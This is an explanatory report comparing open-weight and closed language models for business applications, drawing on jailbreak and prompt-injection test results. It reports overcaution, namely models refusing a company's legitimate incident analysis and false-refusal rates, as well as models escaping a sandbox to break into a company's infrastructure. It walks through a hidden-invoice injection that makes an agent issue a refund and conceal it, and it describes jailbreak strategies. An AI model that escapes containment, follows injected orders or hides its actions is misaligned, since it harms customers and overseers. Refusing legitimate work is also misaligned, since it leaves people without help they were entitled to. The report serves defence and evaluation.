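# Do open-weight or closed AI models make safer business applications?

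## What is being compared, and what counts as safe

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Businesses build applications on these models, such as customer service assistants and coding tools. Most cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, so they either download one whose developer has published the weights or pay for access to one whose developer keeps the weights private.

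An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model's weights stay with its developer or licensed hosts, and customers usually reach the model through an online service. Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, from the newsletter aicentral, lists recent open-weight models including Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss and GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

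OpenAI and Google have each released both open-weight and closed models. So has Meta, which is known for its open-weight Llama models but released a closed one, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Comparing open-weight with closed models therefore doesn't mean comparing two groups of companies. If one model proves safer than another, the reason may be how its developer trained it or how a business set it up, and may have little to do with whether its weights are public.

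### Open weights are not open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, divides a model into three components in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026): the training data, the weights, and the code that prepared the data and ran the training. The developer of an open-weight model releases only the weights. An open-source model comes with the weights, the code, and either the data or a detailed account of how the developer assembled it. The initiative's example is Olmo, from the research institute Ai2. Because Ai2 released the full training data and copies of the model saved during training, researchers could insert new information into the data and watch the model memorise or forget it. Outsiders could not repeat that experiment on a model released only as weights.

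Some releases fall between fully open and fully closed. In a 2024 report on open models, the US government agency NTIA described how developers might give weights to vetted researchers but not to the public, or release components in stages while they look for problems.

The distinction limits what a business can verify. It can fine-tune an open-weight model, that is, train it further on a smaller set of its own examples, but it cannot look up what the original training set contained. Licences also differ. The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* that open-weight licences are increasingly bespoke, and that some cap the volume of use or forbid using the model's outputs to train a competitor. Several of the best-known models, though not Llama, have standard permissive licences, but these give no information about the training data. According to aicentral, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and gpt-oss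 are under Apache 2.0, and GLM-5 is under MIT.

### Four ways to run a model

An application's security depends heavily on who runs the model from day to day, but whether the weights are open determines only who may hold a copy. The deployer is the company that builds and runs the application. A provider is an organisation that runs a model and sells access to it. Either may operate the inference server, the software that loads the weights and answers requests. Either may also run filters, which are separate checks on what enters or leaves the model.

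In the simplest arrangement, the deployer rents a closed model from its developer, sending requests to the developer's servers and receiving answers back. The think tank Brookings argues in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) that full control over deployment gives developers of closed models a strong incentive to keep their products up to date and build careful guardrails.

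A deployer can use a closed model through a cloud platform. For example, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service sells access to OpenAI's models. The models are still closed, but the deployer's contract is with Microsoft.

An outside host can do the same with an open-weight model. Cooley calls such firms managed inference providers and notes that they may offer support, contractual protections and established security controls, though they are also another vendor to vet. Microsoft also hosts open models, including NVIDIA's, through its Foundry service, according to Salvator (2026) in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs*. Even insiders can't always tell who has checked the hosted copy. In the forum post *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, Ng (2025), a Microsoft employee, noticed an open model in the Azure catalogue with no security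 scan and asked whether Microsoft ran its own checks.

Self-hosting means running a model on machines that the deployer controls, whether it owns or rents them. Prompts and customer records can stay on those machines, which Cooley considers a main advantage. But the deployer also has to control access, maintain the system, monitor usage, guard against inappropriate content and manage vulnerabilities. It may also lack the indemnities that many hosted services offer, under which the provider covers some of the cost if, for example, an output infringes a copyright.

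The table shows the usual division of control. Contracts vary, especially in the two middle columns. In every arrangement, the deployer can add its own filters and log what its application does.

| | Closed model from its developer | Closed model through a cloud platform | Open-weight model run by an outside host | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Developer, which licenses the platform to run them | Host controls the copy in use; anyone may hold another | Deployer controls the copy in use; anyone may hold another |
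| Inference server | Developer | Platform | Host | Deployer |
| Filters around the model | Developer | Platform, developer or both | Host, if it offers any | Deployer |
| Logs of requests to the model | Developer | Platform | Host | Deployer |
| Updates | Developer | Developer issues them; platform decides when to offer them | Host chooses which version to run | Deployer |

Below the first row, the outside-host column resembles the two closed columns much more than the self-hosted one. For example, evidence about badly secured private servers applies to self-hosting but not to an open-weight model that a competent host runs.

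Openness itself changes the first row. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warns that people can quickly and cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and that harmful capabilities can spread irreversibly once the weights are released. But a criminal who removes the safeguards from a private copy does not change the copy that a business runs. Whether such misuse counts against building an application on the model depends on what "safe" means.

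### Two meanings of safety

Much of the public argument about open weights concerns misuse, in which the model's own user seeks help with a weapon, a fraud or a cyberattack. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and users look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its training or instructions forbid. Some jailbreaks fit into one message, while multi-turn attacks use several and adapt to the model's replies. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in a given test.

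A second concern for a business is protecting itself, its customers and its data from attackers and from the model's own errors. These problems can arise even when the user means no harm. The characteristic attack is prompt injection, in which text makes an application follow an attacker's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides that text in material the application reads, such as an email or a web page. The model's errors include false refusals, in which the model or a filter blocks a legitimate request.

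The two kinds of safety conflicted in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. According to Brookings, Hugging Face first asked two closed Anthropic models, Claude Opus and Fable, to help analyse the intrusion. They refused much of the work because their guardrails did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. The investigators got further with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, in a version that NVIDIA had compressed to run faster. The refusals were defensible as protection against misuse, since the next person with the same request might be an attacker, but they left Hugging Face with less help after a break-in. This is a single case, retold in a Brookings essay that favours open weights, and investigators of break-ins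 make far more alarming requests than most business users do.

Scale AI, which sells further training for open models, explains in *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) that each of its new tests pairs a request the model should decline with a similar, legitimate one it should complete, because a model that refused everything would look safe but be useless. Other measures combine the two meanings of safety. The security vendor F5 Labs, in *chinese open weight ai models cybersecurity risks and rewards*, scores models on an index that covers both common jailbreaks and prompt injections, so a buyer who sees only the total cannot tell which of the two a model resists.

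### An insurer's assistant

Consider an insurer that puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant reads the documents that customers attach to their claims, looks up policies and can issue small refunds without asking a member of staff. Since it has tools and acts with them over several steps, it is an agent. A good deal can go wrong:

- A customer jailbreaks it into drafting a false claim, or into abuse that then circulates under the insurer's name.
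- A repair invoice contains a line in white type that tells the assistant to approve a refund, or to include another customer's policy details in its reply.
- With no attacker anywhere near, it misreads an exclusion and promises cover that the policy does not give.
- It refuses to handle a claim because the customer has described an assault.
- It treats claimants differently according to their names or the quality of their English.
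- A customer takes it for a human adviser and leans on it for a decision that needed one.
- An intruder reaches the server or the logs, where medical reports and bank details have piled up.
- The model file carries a backdoor, hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only on a particular trigger. The insurer has no provenance for the file, meaning no evidence of where it came from or whether anyone has changed it.
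- The insurer fine-tunes the model on old claims and weakens its refusals without noticing.
- An update changes the assistant's answers overnight, or a known flaw stays open because nobody at the insurer is in charge of updates.

Only the first of these is mainly about misuse. A model could pass every misuse test and still follow the hidden line in the invoice, because a refund request doesn't look dangerous. Issuing refunds is the assistant's job, and the problem is who gave the order. Conversely, a model that would readily explain how to pick a lock might run this assistant for years without harm, as long as it ignored instructions inside documents and the refund tool enforced a low limit. That limit is part of the insurer's own software and works the same way with any model.

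### The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper

In October 2026 Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, guidance for companies in roughly the insurer's position. Scale AI, in *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), describes it as a taxonomy of risks with evaluations to measure them. Markovic, in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), reports the guidance's central claim that “weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk”. The model, its use and the safeguards around it determine the risk together. Michael Scovetta of Microsoft, who announced the paper in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026), added that open and closed models can share many underlying risks, and that how these materialise depends on the deployment.

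The paper sorts the risks into five categories and divides those into 30 specific types. The insurer's problems cover all five categories, and every one of them could happen with a closed model. The doctored invoice is a cybersecurity risk, and the leaked medical reports are a data protection risk. The abusive replies are a content risk, the customer mistaking the assistant for a person is a human and AI interaction risk, and the unequal treatment of claimants is a bias risk.

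Open-weight and closed models differ in who supplies the controls. Markovic reports that closed models frequently come with guardrails and security monitoring from the provider, while developers often distribute open-weight models as bare files. Anyone who holds the weights can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour, so the provider's safeguards are, in the paper's words, “no longer universally enforceable”. An insurer that hosts its own model has to build or buy filters and monitoring, and check where the model file came from. Cooley, a law firm that doesn't sell chips or models, gives a very similar account of which responsibilities pass to the deployer.

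The central claim seems right, but it depends heavily on the word "alone". If the controls pass to the deployer and many deployers fail to replace them, applications on open-weight models will tend to be less safe in practice, even though nothing in the weights makes them so. The argument is equally consistent with the opposite outcome, in which a careful insurer builds stricter controls than any provider offers. Which outcome is more common is a question of fact that can't be answered with a taxonomy.

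Both firms also have a financial interest in the choice. NVIDIA publishes open models for businesses and licenses software that companies can use to host such models themselves. Microsoft rents out NVIDIA's systems through Azure, hosts NVIDIA's open models and sells access to OpenAI's closed ones, so it earns money whichever kind a customer chooses. In July 2026 both companies signed an open letter in favour of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026); Anthropic, which also sells closed models, had not signed.

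Soon after the paper, on 1 December, NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench, a set of risk definitions, tests and training methods that builds on its work with Microsoft. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026) reported that companies can use NVIDIA's own software to deploy the models they have hardened with it. Such sponsors are likely to present the risks of open weights as manageable with the kind of product they sell. Their warning that provider safeguards can be lost is more credible because it makes open-weight models look like more work, although it also helps sell the tools that do that work.

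## Resistance to jailbreaks in comparative tests

Some of the worst publicity for open-weight models has come from jailbreak tests. In early 2025, researchers from the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent 50 common jailbreak prompts to R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 blocked none of them, while other leading models were at least partly resistant.

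Cisco has since published two larger studies. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models and found that multi-turn attacks succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published six months later, tested 15 closed models and found success rates between 7.89% and 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. Cisco sells software that tests and guards AI applications, and the first paper recommends such products.

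### From a prompt to a percentage

Testers start with a set of harmful requests, often disguised in a way that has worked before, and the choice of set strongly affects the result. Cisco drew its first set of single-message attacks, 1,024 per model, at random from a private database. Its second set had 2,006 per model, some chosen because they tended to succeed. Conley and Chang therefore warn against reading their rates as an estimate of how often attacks work in the real world.

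A single-turn test uses one prewritten prompt, but a multi-turn test needs an attacker to continue the conversation, and testers usually use another language model. Cisco's 2025 study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model much less capable than most of the models it attacked. The study gave it 96 harmful goals and five general strategies, such as escalating gradually, adopting a persona or splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. A more capable attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

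GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each attack succeeded, and Chang and colleagues warn that its verdicts may include both false alarms and misses. Such errors can greatly distort results. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a standard automatic judge to estimate that 150 small models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time on average. After checking a sample of the judge's labels by hand, the team lowered the estimate to 27.8%, because the judge had often failed to recognise refusals.

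A published jailbreak rate depends on the model, the prompts, the attacker and the judge. Rates can still rank models usefully within a single test, where conditions are the same for every model, but they are much harder to compare across tests.

### Eight open-weight models and fifteen closed ones

The table combines Cisco's two studies, sorted from highest to lowest multi-turn rate. It leaves out six closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose multi-turn rates were all between 12% and 17%.

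| Model | Weights | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | Closed | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Phi-4 | Open | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Open | 7.42% | 48.36% |
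| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | Closed | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Nova Micro | Closed | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | Closed | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Open | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Closed | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The closed models did better as a group, with an average multi-turn rate of about 28%, against 64% for the open-weight models. Ten of the 15 closed models had a lower rate than any open-weight model. But the ranges overlap considerably. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, both closed, did worse than half of the open-weight models.

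In single-turn tests, however, Amazon's three Nova models and both versions of Grok failed more often than the worst open-weight model did in its own test. All eight open-weight models and most of the closed ones did worse over several turns than over one, but the Nova models did better. Nova 2 Lite failed a third of the single-turn tests but had the best multi-turn result in either study, so a buyer who looked only at single-turn rates would have rejected it.

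Grok 4.1 Fast appears twice because Cisco tested it with and without reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Turning this mode on cut the multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47% against the same attacks. That 45-point drop is larger than the gap between the two groups' averages. A deployer may well turn reasoning off to get faster or cheaper answers without suspecting that it affects safety.

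The lowest open-weight result also needs caution. It comes from Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has only a billion parameters and is far too weak for most business work. Chang and colleagues suggest that its low rate reflects Google's emphasis on safety training, but this looks doubtful now that Google's Gemini 3 Pro has one of the worst closed results. A very small model may have trouble following a long, deceptive conversation to its harmful end.

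The kind of content an attack produces also matters to a company like the insurer, which seems more likely to be embarrassed by abuse under its name, or by advice it isn't qualified to give, than by a bomb threat. Among the closed models, single-turn attacks succeeded most often when they sought hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) or specialised advice (23.18%). Multi-turn attempts to produce bomb threats succeeded only 3.70% of the time, though Cisco made just 54 of them.

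### Why the two studies cannot be subtracted

The difference between 64% and 28% does not measure the effect of openness alone. The studies were six months apart, which is a long time in this field. The open-weight models ranged from one billion parameters to hundreds of billions, while the closed models' developers mostly keep sizes secret. Cisco also used different prompts in the second study and did not identify its attacker or judge in the paper.

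The two studies may not count the same thing. The first scored whole conversations, while the second scored "attacks", with an average of 4.8 per conversation. If these are successive attempts in one exchange, a model that resisted four and gave way on the fifth would score 20% in the second study and 100% in the first. However, the second study had about 97 conversations per model with nearly five attacks in each, close to the first study's 96 goals with five strategies for each. This suggests that the second study's "conversations" correspond to the first's goals and its "attacks" to the first's strategies, in which case the two measures may match.

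Cisco also tested the models without the filters or system prompts that a finished application would have. A system prompt is the instruction a deployer gives a model before any user writes to it, for example to be friendly and discuss only insurance. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, measured how much such instructions affect resistance to jailbreaks. They prepared attacks on seven older open-weight models with no system prompt, then repeated the same attacks after using a system prompt to give each model one of five personalities, such as agreeable or conscientious. None of these prompts concerned safety.

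In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. In the most extreme case, the success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%. A personality also reduced the success rate of one attack on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. The same personality raised the rate in some combinations and lowered it in others, so none can be recommended as safe. When the team tried 15 role prompts of the kind that ordinary users share, the change in success rate ranged from −10 to +50 percentage points.

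Park and colleagues tested no closed models, and newer models may be steadier. But deployers can't assume that a published jailbreak rate for a bare model will hold once they add their own instructions. They have to rerun the attacks on the finished application, whether the model is open-weight or closed.

### Margins of error

Cisco reports its rates to two decimal places, which makes them look more precise than they are. If a model gives way to a share p of n independent attacks, the 95% margin of error on each side of p is roughly

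1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Cisco made 6,986 multi-turn attacks on 15 models, an average of about 466 per model. The attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 24.68% of the time. Assuming GPT-5.4 received the average number of attacks, the margin of error is about 3.9 percentage points, so its rate under these test conditions is probably between 21% and 29%. GPT-5.2's rate of 23.50% is too close to GPT-5.4's to tell them apart.

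The formula assumes that each attack is a fresh and independent trial. But if a model that gives way once in a conversation tends to give way again, the second success tells us little that is new. The effective sample is then

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of attacks in a conversation and r is the correlation between their outcomes. If r is 0, the effective sample stays at 466. If all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together, r is 1 and the sample shrinks to the number of conversations, about 97. GPT-5.4's margin then grows to about 8.6 points. The true margin lies somewhere between the two, and Cisco acknowledges that its own margins may be too narrow.

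Whether the attacks were independent affects which differences are credible. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 16.20%, about 8.5 points below GPT-5.4. If the attacks were independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, so Claude did better. If their results were correlated, the margin is about 11 points and the difference could be due to chance. The 45-point effect of Grok's reasoning mode is credible under either assumption.

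The formula doesn't work for the early test of DeepSeek R1, because all 50 attacks succeeded, which makes p(1 − p) zero and gives a margin of zero. When every attempt has the same result, a common rule of thumb is to allow a margin of 3/n, which puts the true success rate of attacks on R1 above roughly 94%. Fifty prompts were enough to show that R1 was very weak against that kind of attack, but they would have been far too few to distinguish between two moderately good models.

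Training is another source of chance, and running more attacks won't remove it. A developer that trained a model twice with the same data and method would get two slightly different models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues measured how much this matters using 25 collections of training data. For each collection, they took three separately trained models of a billion parameters, gave each one the same safety training twice with the examples in a different order, and attacked all 150 resulting models with 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

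The data accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded. The particular training run accounted for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, so about half of the variation came from things that no developer chooses. When a single model's rate was used to estimate the rate for its data collection, the standard error was 3.44 points, so two models built the same way with similar data could easily differ by up to 9 or 10 points. Nobody has done this experiment on large commercial models, because training one several times would cost too much.

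This matters a good deal when someone takes a gap of a few points as evidence that open weights, or one company's methods, make models less safe. A buyer choosing between two named models can mostly ignore it, because the buyer only needs to know how those particular weights behave, whether or not luck improved them.

### A test with an open-weight model on top

The order of the two groups looks quite different in *aiXamine*, where Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested 121 open-weight and closed models on the Qatar Computing Research Institute's platform of the same name. The platform scores jailbreak resistance from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.46. Among the best-known closed models, Claude-4.5 scored 98.46, GPT-5 scored 90.21 and Gemini 3 scored 70.35.

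Those names are misleading, however. According to the paper's appendix, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. These are the smaller, cheaper models in their families. The team last tested them in late 2025, so a company buying today would be offered newer ones. But the team also left the providers' own filters on, which should have helped the closed models, and Qwen3.5-27B still came first.

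The score is the average of three tests. Two use fixed methods to disguise a request. In the third, called PAIR, an attacking model rewrites the request based on the target's replies.

| Model | First fixed test | Second fixed test | Adaptive test (PAIR) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (open) | 99.72 | 99.65 | 99.00 | 99.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 99.52 | 99.88 | 96.00 | 98.46 |
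| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 99.79 | 87.98 | 88.00 | 91.92 |
| GPT-5 mini (closed) | 98.82 | 96.80 | 75.00 | 90.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview (closed) | 94.90 | 96.15 | 20.00 | 70.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 78.72 | 62.70 | 2.00 | 47.81 |

Qwen3.5-27B, Claude Haiku, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash all scored about 95 or more on both fixed attacks, so those tests barely separate the better models. Nearly all of the gap between Qwen and Gemini comes from PAIR. Fixed attacks can show that a model falls for well-known tricks, as Llama 3.3 did, but not that it will hold up against someone who changes approach after a refusal. A developer may also have trained its model on the prompts in a public test. Averaging all three tests partly hides how badly Gemini 3 Flash did on PAIR, the test that most resembles a determined attacker.

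PAIR also gives some reason to trust the rough order in Cisco's results, because the four models with both a PAIR score and a single multi-turn rate from Cisco rank in the same order on both. The attacks in PAIR succeeded 98% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B, 90% against Phi-4, 28% against gpt-oss-20b and 4% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Cisco's multi-turn rates for the same models were 87%, 54%, 40% and 14%. Grok 4.1 Fast, which the attacks in PAIR beat 62% of the time, fits that order with Cisco's rate for reasoning on (43%) but not with its rate for reasoning off (88%).

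Qwen3.5-27B had an excellent score for jailbreak resistance but was weaker on other tests. In a test of toxic language it scored 31, against 95 for Claude Haiku. It also answered only 43% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, while Haiku answered 81%, Gemini 3 Flash 91% and gpt-oss-120b just 15%. Across all the models in the study, better jailbreak resistance tended to go with more false refusals, though the correlation was moderate (−0.39). For the insurer, more false refusals would mean turning away more customers with legitimate claims.

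### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the government. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warns that security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models may put application developers and consumers at risk. CAISI compared three versions of DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The DeepSeek models were easier to jailbreak with publicly known prompts.

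CAISI's conclusion concerns the developer rather than open weights in general. It compared DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with two American developers, and the American models included gpt-oss, which also has open weights. CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own machines, which it could only have done with the open-weight models, so its DeepSeek results leave out any filters in DeepSeek's own online service.

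Renting the model from DeepSeek may not do much to prevent jailbreaks, since a newer test, *Security Stress Test*, reported success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's official service.

### Openness or the developer

Separating the effect of openness from the effect of the developer requires a test that runs the same attacks on open-weight and closed models and includes developers that make both. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. The researchers gave 25 models from nine developers the same 1,200 harmful requests, first in plain language and then in an altered style. Three of the 25 models also judged by majority vote whether each answer was unsafe, and people checked a sample of 600 answers.

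With plain requests, the open-weight models gave unsafe answers 10% of the time on average and the closed models 7%. The change of style raised these figures to 54% and 33%. Bisconti and colleagues write that closed models have no systematic advantage, but this doesn't fit the averages in their own tables, where closed models did about 21 points better after the change of style.

Most of that advantage came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which made six of the 13 closed models. None of the six had a rate above 10%. Without any of the two companies' models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the averages are 62% for open-weight models and 57% for closed ones. Cisco's closed group also consists largely of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which made nine of the 15.

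In the altered-style test, the developer accounts for about 95% of the variation in results between the 25 models, and whether the weights are open accounts for about 15%. Part of this gap comes from the number of groups, because sorting the models at random into nine groups would account for about a third of the variation, while sorting them into two would account for about 4%. The two shares also overlap, because six of the nine developers had only open or only closed models in the test. Even so, the developer is a much better guide to a model's result than whether its weights are open.

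The other three developers had models of both kinds, which allows a more direct comparison:

| Developer | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b 8.94%, gpt-oss-20b 23.26% | GPT-5 6.14%, GPT-5 mini 3.73%, GPT-5 nano 1.47% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-32B 69.05% | Qwen3-Max 55.44% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 69.42%, Mistral Small 65.46% | Magistral Medium 77.19% |

The closed models from OpenAI and Alibaba resisted jailbreaks somewhat better than the same developers' open-weight models, while Mistral's closed model did worse. OpenAI's larger open-weight model came within 3 points of GPT-5 and scored far above every closed model from Google, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral. Three developers are too few to settle whether openness affects resistance, and the models in each row also differ in size and age. But these results show no clear sign of a large, consistent effect.

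Openness may still affect resistance to jailbreaks indirectly, because some developers seem to put less effort into safety training when they expect deployers to add their own safeguards. Chang and colleagues quote Meta as saying that developers who use Llama are "in the driver seat to tailor safety", and Mistral as acknowledging that Large 2 has no moderation mechanisms. They infer that these approaches explain the high rates for both models, which is plausible, though they didn't test it. If they are right, a company that downloads one of these models and adds no safeguards has misunderstood what it was getting. The gpt-oss models show that a developer can also publish weights without leaving the safeguards to deployers.

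On this evidence, jailbreak resistance varies mostly with the developer, and openness explains little more once the developer is known. Changing the settings or system prompt can shift a single model's jailbreak rate by more than the average gap between open-weight and closed models. Results for the particular model, tested as the company will use it, are therefore a much better starting point for a buyer than whether the model is open or closed.

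These comparisons don't capture one effect of openness. Cisco and aiXamine attacked the models only by sending them messages, as a customer would. An attacker who knows which open-weight model the insurer runs can download a copy, inspect its internal values and have a program search in private, for as long as it takes, for a prompt that works. Against a closed model, the attacker has to search through the provider's service, where the provider may notice and close the account.

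A prompt found in this way may well work on the insurer's copy, even if the insurer has trained the model further. In the experiment by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, almost the same prompts jailbroke two models that had the same initial training but separate safety training, with a correlation of 0.984. When the initial training run differed, the correlation fell to 0.811. However, the safety training differed only in the order of its examples. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own material could change the model's weak points more than this reordering did.

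## Prompt injection in applications that read documents and use tools

A jailbreak requires a user who wants the model to misbehave, but an indirect prompt injection can reach the insurer's assistant through an honest customer who doesn't know what is in the file. The injection works because the model receives the insurer's instructions, the customer's question and the customer's documents as a single run of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to follow.

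### A hidden line in a repair invoice

Suppose a dishonest garage adds a line in white type to its invoices. The line is an instruction to refund £400 to an account the garage controls, worded like a notice from the insurer's claims system.

1. A customer uploads the invoice and asks how the claim is going.
2. The insurer's software extracts all the text from the file, including the white type, and adds it to the model's input below the system prompt and the customer's question.
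3. The model works out what to write next. Usually it treats the invoice as something to summarise, but if the hidden line looks enough like a genuine order, the model acts on it.
4. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the details it needs. Here these are the refund tool, the amount and the garage's account.
5. The insurer's software carries out the call, which looks just like one that a legitimate request would have produced.
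6. The model tells the customer that the claim is progressing normally.

If the assistant can also send email, a similar line could make it send out another customer's medical report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email whose hidden text makes an assistant forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without having to pick a victim. The garage's invoice template would spread in much the same way.

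Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against prompt injection, because an injected order, such as one to issue a refund, can look harmless. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model never refused to help in ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, yet none of the publicly known injection attacks worked on it. Developers can train a model to ignore orders inside documents, but this takes different training from teaching it to refuse harmful requests.

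### CAISI's hijacking tests

CAISI calls these attacks "agent hijacking". In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, it ran agents in a simulated environment and exposed them to instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on US frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. NIST's announcement gives no separate hijacking rate for gpt-oss, so the 12-fold gap, like the jailbreak results from the same evaluation, is evidence about DeepSeek more than about open-weight models in general.

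The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is more informative. CAISI placed agents in a mock office and hid attacks in invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The attacks aimed to make the agents carry out four malicious tasks. For each model, CAISI first tried 31 public attacks on a separate set of scenarios and kept whichever worked best, as a real attacker might. Even so, the chosen attack had a success rate of zero against GLM-5.2.

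CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The test covered only one malicious task and one location for the hidden instructions, with five runs per model. The closed models ran with their providers' safeguards, while the open-weight models had none beyond their training. This fairly compares renting a closed model with hosting an open one with nothing added, but some of GLM-5.2's shortfall may come from the missing safeguards rather than the model itself.

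As with jailbreaks, a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. In an earlier test, CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks succeeded far more often once the testers developed new ones for that version.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a security company, has organised large public competitions to make AI agents misbehave. It ran the first with the UK AI Security Institute for a month in spring 2025, setting 44 harmful behaviours as targets and awarding $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded.

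Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded far more often than attacks typed straight to the agent. When the aim was to extract confidential information, indirect attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time and direct ones 7.8%. These rates appear to cover only some of the 1.8 million attempts. When the researchers tested models on a selected set of attacks, one attempt produced between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them in most models.

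*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition limited to indirect injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. The harmful action always resembled the agent's normal work. In one scenario, participants had to use a marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's reply also gave the user no hint of what had happened.

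Participants could read the conversation before writing the attack, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could watch the agent's response and try again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how easily a single message can hijack these agents.

Attacks succeeded at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was in between at 4.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1 failed at least once in every scenario they were tested on, while Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, and their companies helped design the scenarios, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

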